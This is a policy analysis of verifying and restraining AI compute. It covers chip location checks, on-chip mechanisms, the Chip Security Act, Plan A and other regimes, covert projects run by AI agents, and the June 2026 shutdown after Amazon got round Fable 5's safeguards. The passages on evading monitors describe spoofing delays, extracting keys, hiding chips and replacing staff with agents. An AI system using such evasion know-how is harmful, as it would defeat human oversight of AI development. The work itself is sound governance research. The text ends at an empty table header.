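| What the control needs | Examples | Ansari's rating | Can the owner decline it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | Cloud billing records, site power readings, inspections | Currently deployable | A cloud tenant can't; a company with its own data centre can, unless a law gives inspectors access |
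| A software agent | Workload classification, location checks | Currently deployable for classifying cooperative customers' work, otherwise near-term | Yes, by not installing it |
| A firmware update | Offline licensing, metering with existing counters | Requires R&D | Yes, by keeping the old firmware |
| Equipment around the rack | Limits on network bandwidth | Near-term | Yes, but not secretly |
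| New silicon | Built-in meters, off-switches, guarantee processors | Requires R&D | Only by using other chips |

Ansari rates a mechanism "currently deployable" if production systems or working prototypes exist. A near-term mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research, and one that requires R&D is plausible but has no working prototype. The lowest rating, "speculative", is for ideas with no clear route to a product, such as a chip that starts a training run only after several governments have signed their approval. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

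Some of these ratings are already dated. Ansari put workload attestation in the R&D category partly because the survey's sources said Nvidia's confidential computing didn't support jobs that ran across several GPUs, which it now does. Ratings for new silicon will probably change more slowly, since a company has to design and manufacture a chip before anyone can attack it.

The short-lived US reporting rules of 2023 showed that governments can ask cloud providers for records they already keep. But Ansari notes that nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a customer tried to cheat.

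An owner can leave a software agent off some machines or decline a firmware update. The manufacturer can pressure owners by withholding later drivers, security fixes and technical support. That would probably persuade a company that serves millions of customers, but a laboratory that only wants to keep running experiments could manage with old software for a long time.

Installing equipment around the rack requires the owner's cooperation, since somebody has to enter the building and connect it. But the verifier can easily tell if the owner refuses, which makes rack-level equipment the most promising way for rival states to control existing hardware.

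### How quickly new chips outnumber old ones

Owners can't avoid controls built into new chips by simply skipping an installation, but these controls would take years to introduce. CNAS estimated 18 months to four years for development alone and, Ansari reports, allowed another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. That makes five and a half to eight years in total, so a programme that began now would finish between mid-2032 and late 2034.

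How long the second stage takes depends on how fast the world adds chips. Suppose that installed computing capacity doubles every T months and that, from some date, every new chip contains the mechanism. After t months the total is 2^(t/T) times as large as at the start, so the share without the mechanism is:

old share = 2^(−t/T)

| Time since the first chips with the mechanism | Old share if capacity doubles every 6 months | Old share if capacity doubles every 12 months |
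|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 50% |
| 2 years | 6% | 25% |
| 3 years | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| 4 years | 0.4% | 6% |

If total capacity doubled every year, 6 percent of it would therefore still lack the mechanism after CNAS's four years. With a six-month doubling time, the share would fall to 6 percent after two years. Ansari's six-month figure is for the computation used to train frontier models, which can grow faster than the stock of chips because companies can devote more of their chips to one run or train for longer, so the six-month column may be too optimistic.

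Reducing the last few percent by dilution takes much longer. In Plan A, the AI Futures Project hoped to limit unmonitored chips to 0.1 percent of the world's AI compute. If no existing chips had the mechanism, dilution alone would take about ten doublings of capacity to reach that level, which is five years if capacity doubles every six months and ten years if it doubles annually.

The formula also assumes that every new chip has the mechanism. If only a fraction c of new capacity has it, the share without it is:

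(1 − c) + c × 2^(−t/T)

If 80 percent of new chips had the mechanism and total capacity doubled every year, 40 percent of capacity would still lack it after two years, and that share would never fall below 20 percent. Coverage depends on the few firms that can make advanced chips. Ansari warns that this concentration may not last, partly because China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and that the leverage to require a mechanism could disappear before the mechanism is ready.

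An on-chip mechanism might reduce its own coverage by driving buyers to chips without it. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that foreign chipmakers could market their products as free of American compliance functions. It compares this to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidering purchases of the American F-35 fighter jet, partly because of concern that the US could control it through its software. A mild mechanism might therefore reach more of the world's chips than a strict one.

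### What the old chips can still do

Older chips' share of the total falls only because the total grows. A company with 100,000 H100s that lack the mechanism will still have them in two years, except for any that fail or that it retires.

The number of chips without the mechanism also keeps growing until the first chips with it ship. If development takes d months and the stock doubles every T months, the stock will by then be 2^(d/T) times today's. With annual doubling, 18 months of development makes it 2.8 times as large, and four years makes it 16 times as large. With a doubling time of six months, the figures are 8 and 256. Faster growth reduces the old chips' share of the total more quickly once the new chips are on sale, but it also means that far more old chips are made before then.

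Better software then raises what each old chip can do. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every S months:

effective capacity of the old chips = their physical capacity × 2^(t/S)

If S is 12 months, then two years from now 100,000 H100s could do work that would take 400,000 today. Owners of old chips can also improve models that others have trained. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 percent of the computation used in pretraining, according to work that Ansari cites. Letting a model reason for longer can improve its answers without any training.

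Whether dilution helps depends on what a government fears. If it fears that a cheat will overtake everyone else, the old chips' share of the total is the right measure, because better software helps the newer chips too. But if it fears a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, dilution gives no protection, because better software lets the old chips reach that ability with less computation each year, however many new chips there are elsewhere.

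The evidence is mixed on how long old chips will remain useful for research. If the computation used to develop new ideas keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, as it did in Barnett's catalogue, then after two years a fixed stock of chips will be able to develop only about a sixth as many ideas per month. But if that growth mostly reflected larger budgets, the old chips would remain useful for much longer.

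Old chips use more electricity than new ones for the same work, so owners normally have a reason to retire them. A strict control on new chips would give some owners a reason to keep the old ones running.

### Location checks as a test case

Location verification shows how far a control can reach into the existing stock, because Nvidia has already built a version in software and Congress may soon require some form of it. The most discussed method measures delay. A trusted computer, called a landmark server, sends the chip a nonce and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light:

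greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip that replies within 2 milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third more slowly than light in a vacuum, so the true limit is closer to 200 kilometres. An owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make the reply arrive sooner.

The signature comes from the attestation function that modern GPUs already have, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The signature should therefore work on Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre chips without new silicon.

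CSIS describes critics' concern that an owner could deceive the system with proxies, virtual private networks or artificial delays. These tricks are a serious problem for a system that relies on internet addresses or estimates a position by comparing delays to several servers. They are much less of a problem for a system that only sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from a server, because they all add time. A chip in Shanghai already needs at least 25 milliseconds to exchange a message with Singapore. An owner who extracted the chip's key could cheat more effectively by giving it to a machine close to the landmark server.

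A missing reply is harder to interpret than a slow one. AI chips have no internet connection of their own, and some data centres are deliberately isolated from outside networks. CSIS adds that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. If 2 percent of a million chips were switched off or disconnected on a given day, 20,000 would fail to answer, and smuggled chips could be hard to find among them.

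*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the most useful independent assessment. It compares methods by their accuracy, security, repeatability and how well someone else can verify the result. CSET preferred a central system of timed messages, or pings, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It thought this approach would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but that people had paid too little attention to the approach's shortcomings.

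One limit of location verification is its precision. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but it may not show which side of a border a chip is on, and it can't confirm that the chip is in the building its owner declared.

The servers themselves would be cheap. CSIS estimates that 100 to 500 would be needed, at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million. Ansari cites a lower estimate of under $1 million over several years for a few dozen servers. Spread over a million chips, the highest of these figures comes to $12.50 per chip per year. Inspections could cost far more, and so could keeping a record of where each chip is supposed to be. CSET recommends making one organisation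 responsible for that record, even if a chip changes hands several times, and having a certified third party run the servers.

A successful check proves that the chip holding a particular key was within a certain distance of the server at that moment. It doesn't show what the chip was running, how much work it had done or who was using it over the internet. In CSIS's example, a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. The US Commerce Department has addressed part of this gap separately. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), the department announced a rule on 16 November to restrict remote access, because customers could otherwise get round the export controls by using data centres in third countries.

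An AI company that secretly broke a limit on automated research would pass every location check, because its chips would be where they should be. The checks could still help a verifier confirm a company's inventory, but they can't find undeclared chips.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location verification on exported AI chips. The original bill gave the government 180 days to impose the requirement. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows a year.

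*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critical reading by a non-lawyer, quotes the main provisions of that version. The Secretary of Commerce would have to ensure that exported chips have a "chip security mechanism", which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as a periodic audit. The requirement covers only "techniques that are feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment", which in practice favours methods that already work on current chips. Because audits count as a mechanism, the act could take effect without adding anything to a chip.

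Under the act, the Secretary "may" require stronger mechanisms later, but would not have to. The government would first have two years to assess them, and the Secretary would then have up to two more years to require them. If the act became law this month, a requirement could come as late as December 2030.

The requirements apply when a company exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. This wording seems to exclude chips that stay with their current owners and chips that American companies buy and use in the United States. The act is therefore of limited use for governing automated research, much of which takes place at American companies.

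Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an owner might have time to move chips before the auditors arrived. The act would allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of where every exported chip is and who uses it, but wouldn't require it to. Rehman wants the record to be mandatory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty.

The act's prospects improved sharply in early December. Its supporters have been trying to attach it and two other bills on China to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Chow (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026) described that move in July as an escalation of the technology rivalry. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*,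 2026).

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last the measures needed and that congressional leaders could release the final text within days. Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for more than half a century. One of the accompanying bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would go further on sales by stopping Nvidia from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

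### Can the industry do it?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act who once designed computer chips, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the requirements in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

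Foster's recollection alone is weak evidence, but it fits what Nvidia has built. In December 2025, The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that the company had privately demonstrated a location check as an optional software update. The check uses the GPU's confidential computing functions and its communication delay. It is part of a tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, that customers use to monitor their chips' performance.

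On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. They will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would begin. It said that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the company would continue its own checks at customers' sites. The tool is free, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

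This is good evidence that a software control can reach many working chips within about a year. It is also now hard to call basic location checks "potentially infeasible", at least on Nvidia's recent chips. It is still fair to call them "untested" in one respect, because the tool's record so far comes from customers who chose to install it. A smuggler would not run it, and investigators would have to notice that the chip had stopped reporting.

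The coverage is also small. It includes more than 100,000 GPUs, but a single very large cluster can contain that many. The new requirement excludes American companies and does not affect the chips Google designs for itself.

A neocloud could presumably refuse and risk losing its supply of new chips. A headline in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a similar arrangement, in which cloud providers must reportedly join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. The threat of losing supply should work on companies that want to expand, but it would be much less effective on an owner that already had all the chips it needed. That case matters most when progress comes from better software on a fixed stock of chips.

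In August 2025, Nvidia had argued for optional monitoring, so making the tool compulsory for some customers is a considerable change. The company could in principle extend the tool to distinguish training from inference. Fleet Intelligence already tracks chips' performance, and Rahman and Tajdari's classifier needs only ordinary readings of that kind to tell the two apart. Nvidia has announced no such plan, and the readings would still come from machines that the owner controls.

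Foster wants to do more than track where chips are. Reuters described an earlier proposal that would have directed regulators to write rules preventing chips from starting up without a valid export licence. Foster said then that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the technology needed for tracking, and independent experts agreed. He now plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. Applying that requirement to chips already in use would mean persuading owners to install firmware that could later disable their chips.

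### Testing the tools before a law needs them

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), from the Institute for Progress, argues that the US government should start building better verification tools now, before deciding whether to slow automated research. It proposes an AI Verification Consortium to develop and deploy prototypes. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body for testing AI models, would lead the consortium with industry.

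The consortium would set up hardware testbeds shared by government, companies and non-profits, and would coordinate the building of a fully verifiable data centre. CAISI would also run prize competitions funded by philanthropists. Two federal research funders, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the National Science Foundation, would start verification programmes. Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor computing without the other side's cooperation.

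Fist and colleagues chose policies that should be worthwhile even if automated research turns out to be less dangerous than they fear. Verification tools seem to meet that standard, since some of them would also help enforce export controls. They would require money and expert time. The report recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI as a whole, which is less than 0.5% of what Alphabet plans to spend on infrastructure in 2026.

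For chips already in use, the testbeds would probably be the most valuable part. Rahman and Tajdari tested at most eight chips together, and Amodo Design's wiping times for larger systems are extrapolations. Engineers with a few racks of ordinary H100s could measure how often a classifier raises false alarms during weeks of mixed work. They could also test whether bandwidth limits, taps and memory wipes still work when combined, and invite other teams to try to defeat them.

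The builders of a fully verifiable data centre could choose the chips, cables and layout to suit the verifier, so their success wouldn't prove that inspectors could convert a site that a company had built for speed, with several generations of hardware and customers who expect it to stay online. A project to build such a data centre would be more informative if it also converted an ordinary cluster and measured how long the conversion took, what it cost and how much work the cluster lost.

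## Verification regimes built from these parts, and the chips they miss

A verifiable data centre is only one part of an agreement. Governments also have to find the other data centres, decide which research to forbid and deal with any chips that stay hidden. Three detailed proposals combine the mechanisms to do this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task. Plan A, a recommendation the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would let progress continue under joint American and Chinese supervision. The six-layer scheme of Baker and colleagues leaves the rules to states and concentrates on checking compliance.

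| | Draft agreement | Plan A | Six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it allows | Existing models, and training up to 10^24 FLOP, with approval needed above 10^22 | Training up to a ceiling that both countries raise together | Whatever the states agree |
| Who inspects | Coalition inspectors and national intelligence agencies | American and Chinese auditors at each other's sites | The states, partly through devices that both sides have vetted |
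| Essential mechanisms | Chip tracking, and inspectors with physical access | Declared sites, monitoring equipment and public research records | No single one |
| Research on better algorithms | Bans research that leads towards superintelligence | Publishes it, and bans particular methods by negotiation | Out of scope unless it uses thousands of chips for months |

### A halt that starts at 16 chips

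Under the draft agreement, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the larger clusters, and tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms could later reduce the number of inspections. Scher and colleagues don't rely on owners to declare their chips, because they expect each state to suspect the other of hiding some. Intelligence agencies and police would search for hidden chips using sales records, power use and whistleblowers, and inspectors could demand entry to suspected sites.

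The training limit is low. DeepSeek-R1, a leading open model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit. But research could stay under it, because an experiment of 10^21 FLOP is enough to develop about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue. The largest cluster that needs no monitoring, 16 H100s, could run such an experiment in 43 hours at 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, or about 200 a year.

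Scher and colleagues would ban the research itself if it advances towards superintelligence or would undermine verification, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. The size of cluster that inspectors have to monitor would shrink equally fast, so after three years the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to less than one:

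16 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 0.6

Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible. A single discovery could also advance progress much faster than the trend. By the same estimate, the Transformer was equivalent to about two years of progress.

Chips play a small part in enforcing this ban. States would interview researchers, run whistleblower programmes and gather intelligence. At monitored sites, a version of Scher's code review would check that approved training runs used only methods from an agreed list. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute.

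The draft agreement is designed to take effect before AI can automate AI research. If such AI already exists, according to the paper, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would be more invasive. Agents at leading AI companies already complete many research tasks unaided, so a government that signed the draft today would probably need those extra controls.

### Plan A: audited sites and open research

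Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on Plan A, a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains that the United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new chips and locate the existing ones. They would then move nearly all chips to licensed data centres that the other country's auditors could inspect. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, say the initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars and each new data centre would cost perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent more. Each country would still regulate its own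 companies.

The two countries would set a ceiling on what AI models could do and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would pause when models were about as capable as the most gifted human experts, and use those models to study how to make more powerful ones safe.

The most useful idea for automated research in the project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* is to separate that research physically from other work. Inference data centres would run only approved models, and R&D data centres would host all training and experiments. Agents doing AI research would have to run at the R&D sites under stricter controls, and the models that the public uses would be deliberately bad at AI research. Auditors would then have much less need to work out what an agent on a customer-serving chip was doing. However, it is hard to make a model that writes good software but can't do AI research, and none of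 the methods Scher considered is robust yet.

Nearly everything at the R&D sites would be open to the public, including code, prompts and the agents' written reasoning. Anyone could buy computing time there and run experiments on the latest models. The transparency plan relies on it being much harder for a company or country to hide a forbidden run from the whole world than from a small team of auditors.

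Model weights would stay secret, and a cap of about 1 MB/s on outgoing data would help keep them inside. The cap alone is weak because a trillion one-byte weights could still leave in under 12 days, so the plan adds a public copy of everything that goes out.

### The search for a cheaper algorithm

Open research also helps cheats by giving them new algorithms. The transparency plan includes a very rough estimate that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under full openness, 47 percent if researchers worked inside a security boundary and only redacted reports came out, and 14 percent if the researchers couldn't leave either. The plan's main defence is to have fewer new algorithms to leak. Participating countries would improve AI mostly through larger training runs, which a hidden project could not copy without the chips.

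In the forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic thought this fell well short. The critic argued that if researchers can communicate freely, they will probably find a learning method efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware, and restrictions on giant data centres will no longer help. The critic wanted legal limits on what researchers may publish or teach, like those on nuclear weapons.

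One of Plan A's co-authors replied that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, but was open to them if the political will existed and somebody found a way to reduce that harm. Another participant called the criticism overstated because the plan does try to slow algorithmic research. This participant argued that countries could agree to ban methods that worried them, and that companies would have less reason to race for discoveries they had to share. The argument about companies now looks weaker, because another co-author, according to a comment in the same discussion, accepted on a podcast that transparency would not be enough and that most of the slowing would have to come from regulation.

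Regulators may be too slow for that job. Another commenter doubted that they could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. In the commenter's hypothetical, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset, competitors copy the idea, and an overworked American agency takes months to decide that it is dangerous.

The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan also has little detail on how governments would settle such a case. In the scenario's example, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after release, and the two countries' presidents bargain and threaten each other until both agree to a ban. One of the plan's co-authors replied that even this would be better than the present situation, and invited suggestions for something more structured.

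The critic is right on the narrow point that none of Plan A's equipment would detect the discovery of a method that needs almost no computation to test, like some of those in Barnett's catalogue. But another participant pointed out that secrecy creates its own problem, because if the American and Chinese governments both knew of a very efficient method, each could use it without the other finding out. Much depends on whether the biggest gains continue to appear mainly at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found they had in the past.

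### Six layers that could fail together

Baker and colleagues expect any one mechanism to have weaknesses, so they propose six: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each mechanism, once fully built, should be able to verify compliance by itself.

Every layer has to support four checks. The verifier must confirm that declared workloads produced the models and outputs the prover claims, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. It must also account for all the computing time at known data centres, and establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. States might use these checks to verify that developers, before widely releasing a powerful model, test whether it helps people build weapons of mass destruction.

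The three technical layers offer the most detail, but Baker and colleagues expect that a prover could evade them until engineers make substantial progress. The three layers that depend on people need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work.

The value of having six layers depends on their being independent. If each had a 30 percent chance of missing a violation, and the failures were unrelated, the chance that all six missed it would be:

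0.3^6 ≈ 0.0007

The odds of detection are probably much worse for a secret site. A tap or a power meter can't monitor a building that the verifier doesn't know about, so the verifier would have to rely mainly on the other three layers. If those layers failed independently, their combined chance of missing the site would be 0.3^3, or 2.7 percent. But they could fail for the same reason, since they all work better when many people know the secret. If they always failed together, the chance of missing the site would be 30 percent.

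### What 1.5 percent of the world's chips can do

Alexander reports that Plan A's methods should locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The project says its team disagreed about this and that the uncertainty is still substantial.

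These percentages sound small, but the total is large. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives the figure for January 2026, and Plan A's scenario has about 200 million by the start of 2029. At the rate used earlier, hidden chips could do the following:

| Hidden share | H100-equivalents | Experiments of 10^21 FLOP per day | Time to perform 10^25 FLOP |
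|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of 15 million | 15,000 | About 520 | 19 days |
| 1.5% of 15 million | 225,000 | About 7,800 | 31 hours |
| 0.1% of 200 million | 200,000 | About 6,900 | 35 hours |
| 1.5% of 200 million | 3 million | About 104,000 | 2.3 hours |

The last column assumes that all the chips can work on a single run, which would be difficult if they were spread across many sites. Experiments don't have this problem, because eight chips at any site can run one. Even if the typical experiment grows to 10^24 FLOP by 2028, as Barnett's trend implies, the 15,000 chips in the first row could complete one about every two days.

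Power use would help reveal the larger projects. Epoch AI estimates that the 15 million H100-equivalents need over 10 gigawatts, so 1.5 percent of them would draw about 150 megawatts, which is hard to conceal at one site. The smallest share in the table would draw about 10 megawatts, and a cluster of 16 chips only about 11 kilowatts.

Plan A would make hidden chips matter less by building more chips elsewhere. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a forum post about the scenario, quotes an American cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. Three million hidden chips would be 0.06 percent of that. One Plan A co-author thought a covert project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little strategic advantage in such a world, but might gain a lot if other countries had dismantled their chip industries.

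Scher and colleagues think the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. However many chips there are elsewhere, the three million hidden ones could run 104,000 experiments a day and draw on any ideas the rest of the world had published. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that building so many chips is also risky because, if the agreement broke down, the race to superintelligence would be much faster and more dangerous than if the countries had never tried the plan.

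### A hidden project needs fewer people

A secret laboratory used to need a large staff of rare specialists. Governments could notice when these people stopped publishing or moved to a remote site, and any of them might reveal the project. Automated research removes much of this chance of detection, because AI systems running on the laboratory's chips can do the specialists' work.

Suppose a hidden project sets aside 1,000 H100s for its agents and runs a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. At a tenth of peak speed, each chip would generate about 500 tokens per second:

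10^14 FLOP/s ÷ (2 × 10^11 FLOP per token) = 500 tokens per second

Together the chips could support 10,000 agents, each writing 50 tokens per second. A few people could direct these agents to write and monitor a very large number of experiments, though the agents would not equal 10,000 good researchers.

A smaller staff makes whistleblower programmes much less effective. Suppose each person who knows the secret has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it. The formula used for replay then gives a 99 percent chance of exposure for a project with 500 informed staff, and an 18 percent chance for one with 20. Interviews and spying become less effective for the same reason, so automation weakens three of Baker and colleagues' six layers. The site would still need electricians and technicians, but they might not know what it was for.

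The project would also need a copy of a capable model. The transparency plan warns that leaked weights would greatly accelerate covert projects, and proposes to protect them even from states. Security against theft is therefore part of verification, because a good research model, once stolen, could do most of the work that a hidden laboratory would otherwise need staff to do. But such security can't prevent a state from keeping a copy of a model that its own companies trained before the agreement began.

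### Inspectors inside the laboratory

Much of the equipment in these proposals doesn't exist yet. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that even with finished equipment, Plan A would not be "trustless", as its supporters call it, because each side would still have to trust the initial declarations of compute, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and the rules for judging evidence.

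Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, think governments could start without new technology. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. They propose whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with physical access to the sites and read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and telemetry. Choussat and Khoja say most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and save records of the jobs that run on their clusters.

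An inspector who can read the code and the discussion around it can often tell what an experiment is for, which is where this approach is strongest and chip mechanisms are weakest. Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they were research on more capable models. They could also limit how long agents work without supervision, track how much compute the company spends on internal inference, and stop agents from launching training runs on their own.

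The volume of work is a serious obstacle. OpenAI's agents already do several working days' work per researcher every day, far more than inspectors could read. Choussat and Khoja suggest that AI agents could search the records, using either the company's own agents or trusted outside ones. The company's own agents would be a poor choice, since the company would have trained them. Read-only access also shows only what the company's systems record, so inspectors would have to make sure no machines were missing from the logs.

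The main drawback is that foreign inspectors would see the research that AI companies most want to protect. Choussat and Khoja reply that these secrets are already leaking, because employees change jobs and share discoveries widely inside the company, and states can bribe insiders or break into networks. That is a good reason to think inspections would add less leakage than it seems, but the added leakage would still matter for verification. According to the transparency plan, people who regularly enter and leave a research site will almost certainly report most of its algorithms to their governments. Inspectors sent to enforce a slowdown could therefore supply ideas to a hidden project at home.

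To find hidden projects, Choussat and Khoja would compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the compute at declared sites, then check satellite images and electricity use. That should expose an undeclared cluster of 100,000 chips much more reliably than one of 16. They also cite the American and Russian inspectors who counted nuclear warheads on each other's bases for more than two decades. Counting warheads is easier than deciding whether a new training method breaks a rule, and the article reports no test of the method against a laboratory determined to cheat.

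Whole-lab inspection could probably begin much sooner than any regime that depends on new chips. Scher and colleagues also start with inspectors who have physical access. The two approaches would work well in sequence, with inspectors watching the laboratories while engineers install and test the equipment.

### The surveillance objection

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A's optical taps would make it technically trivial for a government to read almost anything people sent to an AI. Plan A forecasts that most of the economy will run on AI, so this would include business plans, legal advice and political strategy. The plan allows some inference with zero data retention, meaning that the provider keeps no record of the conversation. But the essay reports that the full version would be limited to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, only 0.002 percent of the American chip cap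 for 2032, and a weaker, probabilistic version to another 100 million. People could not easily avoid the monitored sites by running a new model themselves, because the plan would ban companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Alexander's reply, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), compares the rules to those on medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies have to register and accept inspections, yet a month's supply costs $14 and most people never notice the system. Plan A would place similar requirements on chip factories, large buyers and data centres. Laptops and phones would need no licence, because training one frontier model on them would take an estimated 5 to 10 percent of all those in the world.

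Alexander concedes that the AI chip industry would become one of the most heavily regulated, that a tax on consumer hardware might eventually be necessary, and that the ban on new open-weight models would reduce people's freedom. But companies already monitor conversations. Before a mass shooting in Canada in February, about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to report the attacker's use of ChatGPT to the police.

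This defence of tracking chips is convincing, but it only partly answers the objection, which is mostly about the contents of inference. A pharmacy register records who bought a drug, whereas a tap on an AI data centre could reveal what a person was thinking about. Alexander says zero data retention would improve on current practice, but the essay's complaint is that a government could drop that protection and keep the rest of the system.

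In reply to the essay, a Plan A co-author said the plan would still work reasonably well with far more private inference and without the ban on open-weight models. Those changes would address much of the objection, but they would somewhat weaken control of automated research, because agents could do AI research in private sessions without leaving a record. The restriction would then depend on the models in those sessions being as bad at AI research as the plan intends.

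## Whether chip-level restraint can act fast enough

Inspectors, taps and licences help only if somebody can act on a violation before the forbidden research produces useful results. Response latency is the time from the start of a forbidden activity until a restraint takes effect. It has five parts: detecting the activity, confirming that it breaks a rule, deciding what to do, getting the decision to the chips or their owner, and stopping the computing.

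Detection is fast on monitored chips, where a classifier needs only 30 seconds of readings. The other steps depend largely on people. The best recent measurement of how quickly a government can complete them comes from the withdrawal of a commercial product, which was probably easier than stopping a secret research project.

### One day to act, nineteen to check

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the general-use version of its Mythos model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what followed. On the night of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told US officials that it had found a way round the model's safeguards. Officials spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model, and at 1 p.m. on Friday they gave it 90 minutes to do so, according to a company source. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the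 US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

The order used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so it had to switch both models off for everyone, as Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains.

About a day passed between Amazon's warning and the shutdown, which is very fast for a government. But the conditions were favourable. One government was dealing with one company on its own territory, and the company obeyed and could turn the models off centrally. A foreign state running a secret project would offer none of these advantages.

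The government also acted before it had settled the technical question. Anthropic said the order gave no details of the concern, and that the flaws it had seen were minor and other public models could also find them. Security specialists later made a similar point in an open letter. White House officials called the order a last resort, according to Fortune (2026). In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official says the government ran its own tests, and that two federal agencies rejected Anthropic's first round of changes as inadequate. The models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

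People still dispute whether the alarm was justified. The government took about a day to act and nearly three weeks to satisfy itself that the problem was fixed. If it had insisted on checking first, it would have acted much later.

### Where the time goes

The table compares the June case with a cluster whose chips have classifiers and offline licences.

| Part of the latency | June 2026 | Monitored cluster |
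|---|---|---|
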